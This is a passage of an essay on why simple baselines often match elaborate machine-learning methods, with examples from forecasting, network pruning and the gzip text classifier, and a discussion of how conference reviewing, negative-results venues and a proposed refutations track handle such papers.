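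| Fast storage | Medium | 2.73 | 0.98 |
| Fast storage | Long | 3.05 | 1.00 |
| Second recording | Short | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Second recording | Medium | 1.56 | 1.02 |
| Second recording | Long | 1.81 | 1.06 |

On every row, DLinear does worse than repeating the last season, and on one row it is worse by a factor of three. PatchTST only roughly matches that trivial predictor. The data were partly predictable, since Chronos-2, a forecaster pretrained on many series, had an error of 0.58 on the first row.

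In *Seeking SOTA*, Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation for these results. They argue that the standard datasets have strong, persistent cycles that linear or statistical models capture well, so complex networks often do no better. They want researchers to add data with sudden breaks, changing volatility and gradual drift, and to include classical baselines in every deep learning paper.

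Their argument limits what anyone can conclude from Zeng and colleagues' result. If a series mostly repeats itself, a weighted sum of past values is close to the best possible forecast, so a Transformer can do only slightly better. The linear model's success then shows that the papers claiming progress on those datasets had weak evidence, but it doesn't show whether Transformers help on irregular series. The cloud-server results suggest that some Transformers do.

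### Pruned networks and the learning rate

Pruning makes a neural network smaller. The usual method is to train a large network, remove the parts that seem to matter least, and fine-tune what is left. This assumes that the learned values of the remaining weights are worth keeping.

In 2019, Zhuang Liu and colleagues tested that assumption in "Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning." They kept the shape of the pruned network, replaced its weights with new random numbers, and trained it from scratch. For methods that remove whole channels, the result was usually at least as accurate as fine-tuning the pruned network. They often trained the small network for more passes through the data, reasoning that each pass takes less computation. Training from scratch was less accurate than fine-tuning in one case, when they removed individual weights from networks trained on ImageNet.

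At the same conference, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin presented what looked like the opposite result. Their lottery-ticket hypothesis holds that a large untrained network contains small subnetworks that can reach the full network's accuracy when trained alone, provided each weight starts from its original random value. Subnetworks given new random values learned more slowly and were less accurate.

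The results conflict partly because Frankle and Carbin removed individual weights, while Liu and colleagues removed channels in most of their tests. Much of the remaining conflict comes from the learning rate. When Liu and colleagues repeated the lottery-ticket test, the original starting values helped at a small initial learning rate of 0.01. At 0.1, the usual choice for such networks, new random values did about as well as the original ones, and accuracy was higher overall than at 0.01.

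In an invented example, a network might score 92% from its original starting values and 90% from new ones at the small learning rate, but 94% from both at the large rate. The two-point gain is real, but anyone who wants an accurate network would use the large rate, where the gain disappears. Frankle and Carbin had themselves reported that their procedure worked poorly at large learning rates on deeper networks unless they raised the rate gradually. Frankle and others later got it to work at large rates by resetting the weights to their values from early in training instead of the very start.

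The two findings are compatible. Liu and colleagues showed that old weights often bring no benefit under good training settings, while Frankle and Carbin showed that starting values can matter, though in a narrower range of settings than readers first assumed.

### Six faults and how to check for them

Scoring errors are the easiest fault to look for. A reader can work out what score random guessing would get under the scoring rule, and check whether the same rule could apply to the competing method. Varying a setting slightly also helps. In Schutte's figures for AG News, gzip scores 87.6% with one neighbour and about 89% with three, so a published 93.7% with two should have looked odd. Finding test examples that also appear in the training data takes a few lines of code.

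A simple method can also win because the paper tests a weak version of the elaborate one. Readers can check for this by looking up the best score others have published for the elaborate method on the same data. On R52, a set of news stories in 52 classes, Jiang and colleagues' run of fastText, a small text classifier, scored 57.1%, far below gzip's 89.6%. An earlier paper had reported 90.9% for fastText with pretrained word vectors. Jiang and colleagues had deliberately excluded pretrained vectors, and they listed the higher score in an appendix. Sometimes the weakness is in the inputs, as with the unreliable feature labels that AxBench gave to sparse autoencoders. Where no published score exists, readers can at least check whether the paper ran the same search over learning rate, training time and input length for both methods.

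Some benchmarks favor simple baselines. Researchers can check for this by testing a trivial predictor and then a different kind of data. If the trivial predictor does nearly as well as everything else, the benchmark can't separate good methods from bad ones. *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* finds very little dependence between the variables in the most widely used forecasting datasets, so a model that treats each variable separately, as DLinear does, loses almost nothing by it. *Beyond Model Ranking* proposes estimating how predictable each example is before judging any model on it, which would show how much room for improvement there is.

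A baseline can also look simpler than it is when the hard work happens elsewhere. A linear classifier on a pretrained network's features is simple only if one ignores the pretraining. Liu and colleagues trained their small networks from scratch, but for some pruning methods the small network's architecture came from pruning a large one. They acknowledged this and suggested that such methods are useful mainly as a search for good architectures. The gzip method is slow at prediction time. Jiang and colleagues needed about six days on eight processor cores to compute the distances for their largest dataset. In one of Opitz's tests, gzip took nearly 16 hours to process a test set that his word-overlap distance handled in about five minutes. A reader can check for hidden work by listing everything that must exist before the baseline can run, including pretrained weights, earlier searches and stored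 data, and by finding out how long one prediction takes.

Some titles and headlines are broader than the evidence. "Gzip beats BERT" was not true of the English datasets, even in the original tables. GDumb seemed to cast doubt on progress in continual learning generally, although its clear wins came mostly in the online tests. A useful check is to restate the claim with its datasets, settings and measure, and see whether it is still interesting.

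The number of datasets matters too. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2025) calculated that researchers could present 46% of methods as the best, and 77% as among the top three, by choosing just four datasets, the number most forecasting papers report. Testing on six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%. Simple-baseline papers also need to test on more datasets, although the paper found that the rankings of classical methods depend less on the choice of datasets than those of recent deep learning methods. Thorough checks take a lot of compute. *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* re-tests eight forecasting models on 14 datasets, which required training about 5,000 networks.

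Last, a "baseline" may be a new method. Its inventors then have the usual reasons to favour it, but calling it a baseline makes readers less suspicious. For example, the AxBench team designed both ReFT-r1 and the benchmark used to test it. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues presented themselves as the first to combine a gzip-based distance with nearest neighbours for sorting texts by topic. Readers can check whether the baseline was in use before the paper, and whether something older and simpler does the same job.

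Evidence that simple classifiers can beat gzip had been available for two decades. In 2002 a physics journal published a similar method that used compression to recognise languages and authors. Goodman's *Extended Comment on Language Trees and Zipping* compared it with Naive Bayes on posts from 20 newsgroups. Naive Bayes made 26 mistakes on 192 test posts, while compression made 91 and took 17 times as long. Jiang and colleagues tested their method on the same newsgroup collection, where it scored 68.5% under the generous rule and a linear classifier on word counts scored 82.7%.

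## How reviewers, conferences and citations treat these papers

Goodman's comparison had been available for two decades when the gzip paper drew wide attention. A correction helps later researchers only if somebody publishes it and they find it. Machine learning papers are mostly published at conferences. Volunteer reviewers, who often have submissions of their own, get a few weeks to read and rate papers, and an area chair then weighs their reviews. Reviewers are used to judging new methods that score higher than old ones. A simple-baseline paper may offer no new method and report only that two methods score about the same.

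### The written rules

Written reviewing rules are fairly favorable to simple-baseline papers. ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing service for the main language-processing conferences, gives its reviewers a list of common complaints that are often poor reasons to mark a paper down, including "This method is too simple". According to the list, the goal is to solve the problem, and simpler solutions are preferable because they break less easily and are easier to deploy. ACL 2021's *Reviewing Advice* already included a version of this warning.

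That entry protects researchers like Daumé, who proposed a simple new method, while other entries protect critics like Lin and colleagues, who didn't propose a method. ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers not to call results "not novel" without naming the earlier work, and not to penalize a paper for negative results or for falling short of the best published score. It also asks them to encourage reimplementations and systematic analyses of earlier work, because so many experiments in the field are hard to replicate.

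Since October 2024, authors have been able to report a review that relies on such a complaint, and the area chair decides whether the report has merit. Since May 2025, "highly irresponsible" reviewers can also lose the right to submit papers in the next cycle. That penalty is aimed at reviews that are extremely short, unprofessional or written by a language model, so it is unlikely to affect a polite reviewer who dislikes simple methods.

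The three largest general conferences have similar rules for 2026 on what counts as a contribution. NeurIPS and ICML say, in almost the same words, that originality does not necessarily require a new method and that new insight from evaluating existing methods is equally valuable. ICLR asks whether a submission contributes new knowledge, and tells reviewers that failing to beat the best published score is not by itself a reason to reject it.

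ICML also has reviewers rate soundness separately from significance, so a careful re-test with a modest result can do well on soundness. But an overall "accept" requires high impact in at least one area of AI, or moderate-to-high impact in several. One example of a "strong reject" is a paper with well-known results, which could include a study that confirms what specialists already suspected.

The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) has less demanding criteria. Reviewers mainly judge whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the claims, and also whether some of the journal's readers would be interested, according to TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*. If the claims go further than the evidence, authors can run more experiments or claim less. Under that rule, reviewers could have asked Jiang and colleagues to score gzip and BERT in the same way and keep only the claims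 the results still supported.

Fewer rules support reviewers who ask for a simple baseline. ACL Rolling Review warns against asking for extra experiments unless the paper's claim depends on them. A simple baseline meets that test whenever a paper claims that its elaborate component raises the score. NeurIPS is more direct about application papers, saying reviewers should expect a comparison with baseline machine learning methods and with any common approach that uses no machine learning.

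ICLR teaches the same habit through an example in its reviewer guide, a review that recommends rejecting a paper on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. The paper's new method beat DQN, a standard algorithm, on small control problems but lost to it on the video game Pong. The reviewer suspects that the authors ran DQN with its default settings, which suit video games, and never tuned it for the small problems. The reviewer also objects that one experiment gave every method the same step size, which may have been the best value for the new method.

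### Negative results and the demand for surprise

Authors submitting to the NeurIPS 2026 main track must choose one of five contribution types and cannot change it afterwards. One type is "Negative Results", for papers whose main contribution is understanding something that doesn't work. Reviewers hold these papers to a high standard of significance and originality. The result has to change how researchers approach an important question and contradict a popular belief. The guidelines give the example of a proof that a linear classifier cannot separate classes with a curved boundary, which would be rigorous, clear and important but would fail on originality because it would surprise nobody.

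A simple-baseline paper could go in this category or in the general one, where evaluating existing methods counts as original. The general category looks safer, because a tie that many people expected would be hard to present as surprising, even if nobody had run the experiment before.

Demanding surprising results also favours mistaken ones. Suppose researchers in two invented fields each compare 100 elaborate methods with a simple one. In the first field, specialists expect the simple method to do well, and it really matches 50 of the 100. In the second, nobody expects it to do well, and it really matches 10. Suppose the researchers find every true match but, through scoring errors or poor tuning, also report a false match for one in ten of the other methods. The first field then reports 50 true matches and 5 false ones, so 91% of its reports are right. The second field, whose reports are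 the surprising ones, has 10 true and 9 false, so only 53% are right. Gzip's win over BERT was a surprise of this kind.

NeurIPS partly guards against this by requiring deeper analysis than the observation that an experiment failed. The shuffled-word test by Shen and colleagues would meet this requirement.

Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, want reviewers to ask for surprise only when a new method fails to beat existing ones, because a predictable failure teaches little. When an established method does worse than people believed, they want reviewers to ask how deeply the paper analyses the failure and whether it endangers existing uses of the method. Most simple-baseline papers report this second kind of result, which Karl and colleagues think already has a better standing and gets published more often.

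They also answer the objection that a failure is worth less than a success because it may come from bad tuning or a bug. They reply that a success may come from lucky settings or hand-picked datasets. The reply is a good one because the usual claim in a machine learning paper, that the new method beats the baseline, includes the negative claim that the baseline can't reach the new method's score. One honest run can show that a method reaches a score, but showing that it can't takes a long search. A paper that claims to beat a baseline therefore needs the same long search as one that reports a failure, and the cases in earlier sections show how often researchers skip it.

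Their most useful proposal is to split reviewing into two rounds. Authors would first submit the question and experimental design without results. Reviewers would decide on that basis, then check the complete paper for soundness. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, for example, could have submitted their rule for choosing papers, their baselines and their tuning budget. If reviewers had accepted the plan, the study would have been published whether or not the neural recommenders beat the baselines. A few dozen studies accepted this way would give a much better estimate of how often simple baselines match published methods.

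### What reviewers do in practice

LazyReview is a dataset of comments from natural language processing reviews that dismiss papers for weak reasons. Slides from a 2025 reviewing class at the University of Edinburgh reproduce its chart of 15 kinds of comment, which include "simple method", "not SOTA" (state of the art), "results negative" and "not novel". "Not novel" is among the most frequent. So reviewers do make the complaints that ACL Rolling Review warns against. But the dataset collects only the weak comments, so it doesn't show what share of all reviews contain one, or how often such a comment leads to a rejection.

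Researchers who complain about reviewing tend to single out the demand for novelty. In *The illusion of peer review*, the blogger probapproxincorrect calls a "weak reject due to limited novelty" a classic, and argues that it pushes authors to overstate how new and useful their work is. Karl and colleagues, who admit that reviewers have rejected some of their own papers for uncompetitive results, argue that reviewers rely on improvements in scores because these are easier to see than novelty and significance. To show that scores are a noisy substitute, they cite an analysis of Kaggle prediction contests, which found several where the winner's gain was smaller than the noise in the evaluation.

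Reviewers also seem to let papers through without simple baselines. *How Low Can You Go?* (Ganguly and Menzies, 2025) cites a survey of 229 software-engineering papers on language models, in which only 5% (about 11) compared their results with a simpler approach. Its own experiments suggest that the omission matters. On more than 100 optimization tasks from the field, such as choosing software settings, very simple methods reached over 90% of the best known result after measuring only a few dozen options.

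Ganguly and Menzies suspect that people are generally biased towards adding things. They cite experiments in which people had to improve a design, for instance by making a LEGO tower hold more weight, and rarely thought of removing a piece. In one replication there were 1,155 additions and 297 removals. The explanation is plausible, but it hasn't been tested on researchers. Incentives would produce the same pattern, because an author whose method ties with a simple one has a weaker paper.

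Reviewers' workload makes it harder to catch any of this. In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues report that NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions that year, after tenfold growth in less than a decade. They argue that finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters usually takes much longer than the weeks a reviewer has. Baselines written by a language model, like those Ellington and colleagues tested, might shorten the work, but NeurIPS forbids reviewers to use language models in its Evaluations and Datasets track.

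### Where the papers appeared

Many of the papers covered so far still got into leading venues, and two won prizes.

| Paper | Subject | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Daumé | Copied features | ACL 2007 |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | Maximum softmax probability | ICLR 2017 |
| Guo and colleagues | Temperature scaling | ICML 2017 |
| Athalye and colleagues | Re-test of nine image-classifier papers | ICML 2018, best paper award |
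| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | Re-test of seven neural recommenders | RecSys 2019, best long paper award |
| Musgrave and colleagues | Re-test of metric-learning losses | ECCV 2020 |
| Prabhu, Torr and Dokania | GDumb | ECCV 2020 |
| Rice and colleagues | Early stopping | ICML 2020 |
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | DomainBed | ICLR 2021 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Linear forecasters | AAAI 2023 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Gzip classifier | Findings of ACL 2023 |
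| Wu, Arora and colleagues | AxBench | ICML 2025 |
| Smith and colleagues | SAE probes | Forum post, 2025 |

The table omits simple-baseline papers whose authors gave up after a rejection, so it can't be used to estimate the acceptance rate. Public reviews won't fill this gap soon. ICML publishes the reviews of accepted papers, but it publishes those of a rejected paper only if its authors agree, and authors who feel they were treated unfairly may be more willing to agree.

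Both prizewinners re-tested many published methods instead of promoting one baseline. Agarwal and colleagues did the same in their 2021 study of deep reinforcement learning, which also won an award at NeurIPS. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but reviewers may value breadth because a re-test of many methods is harder to dismiss as one unlucky comparison.

Smith and colleagues instead published their results as a series of short forum posts because they didn't consider them a good fit for a paper. They never say that a conference rejected the work. The format let them report half-finished comparisons, such as several ways of retraining an SAE on chat data that all worked about equally well. Readers replied on the same page, including Marks, whose work the post discusses. But the team gave up independent review before publication and a place in the conference record, where other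 researchers look for related work.

Karl and colleagues praise "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" (ICBINB), a workshop for disappointing results. According to ICBINB's *reviewer guidelines*, it is part of ICLR 2026, and its theme is where large language models need to improve. Other venues for such results have faded. An online journal for negative results in language processing and machine learning had published little for years when Karl and colleagues wrote, and a 2011 special issue on unexpected results never had a successor.

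### Whether corrections take hold

An award-winning paper can still do no better than a simple baseline. *Privacy for Free*, which won an outstanding paper award at ICML in 2022, claimed that training models on a small synthetic summary of a dataset would protect the privacy of the people in it. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the reply by Carlini, Feldman and Nasr, who found that the method gave no more privacy than a naive baseline and that a standard technique did better. Carlini and his coauthors also showed that the proof assumed something stronger than what it set out to prove.

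In another case the correction barely entered the literature. A 2024 paper reported that its new optimizer (the algorithm that updates a network's weights during training) beat a widely used one. Keller Jordan found that the older optimizer had been badly tuned. He said publicly that researchers wouldn't value a paper pointing this out, so he left the finding on Twitter.

The best-known example involves Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for turning documents into lists of numbers. Its second author has said publicly that his co-author's results could not be reproduced. By 2025 the paper had nearly 14,000 citations, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, and readers had to piece together the problem from comments scattered around the internet. Schaeffer and colleagues also compare a well-known 2019 paper on adversarial examples with a critique of it in *Distill*, a smaller peer-reviewed journal. The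 critique has 2% as many citations as the original.

These figures are hard to interpret because people cite a paper for many reasons, including to disagree with it or to credit a method they used. A 2% ratio would be a bad sign if most of the citing papers relied on the disputed claim, but it would mean little if most mentioned the original only in passing. To find out, somebody would have to sample papers written after a refutation and count how many treat the refuted claim as sound. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that peer-reviewed evidence on what happens after a critique is scarce, and that they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience.

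The evidence on whether later papers use the baselines is better, but mixed. Maximum softmax probability remains a standard comparison ten years on, AutoAttack became the default test on RobustBench, and recent unlearning papers include prompts and filters among their baselines. All of these are easy to run, and a researcher who skips them can expect a reviewer to ask why. Later papers are less likely to adopt a corrected score for an old method. The audits of metric learning and graph learning found that researchers often keep reporting poor scores for older methods. In graph learning, the better scores had already been published, but later researchers either didn't find them or didn't use them.

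Corrections can also arrive late. Agarwal and colleagues studied more than 16 prominent reinforcement-learning papers, some six years old, and concluded that many of the algorithms were not the improvements their inventors had claimed. Schaeffer and colleagues call the study extremely valuable, and point out how much time and money the field had spent in the meantime.

### A track for refutations

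Schaeffer and colleagues want the main conferences to create a separate track for papers that test, criticise or correct earlier work, including work by the same authors. The largest machine learning conferences generally can't force anyone to withdraw a flawed paper or attach a correction to it. Critics can write a blog post, but no independent expert checks it, and the better-known side tends to win. At ICLR they can also leave a public comment, but few people read those.

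They prefer "refutations and critiques" to "reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible and still mislead. For example, anyone who runs the gzip code will get the published scores, but the problem is how those scores were computed. They model their proposal on the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track, which the conference created in 2021 after concluding that its ordinary criteria gave researchers too little reason to work on datasets and benchmarks.

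Reviewers in the new track would apply four criteria:

- The criticism must be correct, with evidence that reviewers can check for themselves.
- It must concern a central claim, method or assumption. Reviewers should reject complaints about credit or small details.
- It must be constructive and deal with the research instead of the people who did it.
- It must matter, which depends on how influential the criticised paper is and how far the criticism changes what researchers believe.

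Reviewers would also check whether the criticised authors knew of the objections and had a chance to respond, and the conference would link the two papers. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that critics might not stay anonymous during review, because some evidence comes from public exchanges such as reports on a code repository. The duplicated Filipino test set was reported this way. They suggest a pilot to test whether the track works.

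They address the objection that main tracks already accept important critiques. The table above gives this objection some support, though it includes only papers that were accepted. They reply that critics have a harder time in review because reviewers often don't care about the criticized work and occasionally have ties to it. They mention a researcher who chose TMLR because it invites reproducibility studies, but still had to push back forcefully against indifferent reviewers. Nobody has measured how much harder it is for critics. Comparing acceptance rates for critiques and ordinary papers that reviewers judged equally sound would be a start.

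Another worry is that the track would fill up with petty or hostile submissions, or that groups would organise campaigns against highly cited authors. The criteria and the right of reply are meant to prevent this, but whether they work would depend on reviewers who are already short of time.

Refutations can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a paper attacking *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, a defence for image classifiers. The paper first claimed that the defence was not robust, but its authors later found errors in their own experiments and revised the claim. Schaeffer and colleagues propose strict standards for refutations and perhaps several rounds of discussion with the original authors, who would be good at spotting an under-tuned version of their own method. Such under-tuning is among the most common faults in simple-baseline papers. But the fourth criterion Schaeffer and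 colleagues propose, like the NeurIPS rule for negative results, rewards critics for overturning popular beliefs. A careful re-test that confirmed the original paper would score poorly on it, although the field also needs those results to know how often published methods hold up.

NeurIPS accepted Schaeffer and colleagues' proposal as a position paper in 2025 and discussed it at a panel, *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem*, alongside papers on machine-written surveys and AI policy. In 2026, none of the main track's five contribution types is for refutations. The closest match is a category in the Evaluations and Datasets track for reproducing, auditing and stress-testing evaluations. Reviewers there should treat exposing failure modes as original work and should not expect a benchmark paper to beat a baseline. DomainBed would fit this category well, and the random controls for sparse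 autoencoders might too. A paper that only shows that one published method loses to a well-tuned older one would fit less well, because the category is about evaluations.

Such a paper could instead go through a journal. NeurIPS (2026) invited 88 journal papers to be presented at this year's conference, and 64 of them came from TMLR. Since TMLR judges papers mainly on whether the evidence supports the claims, a critical paper can now be accepted without surprising its reviewers and still reach a conference audience.
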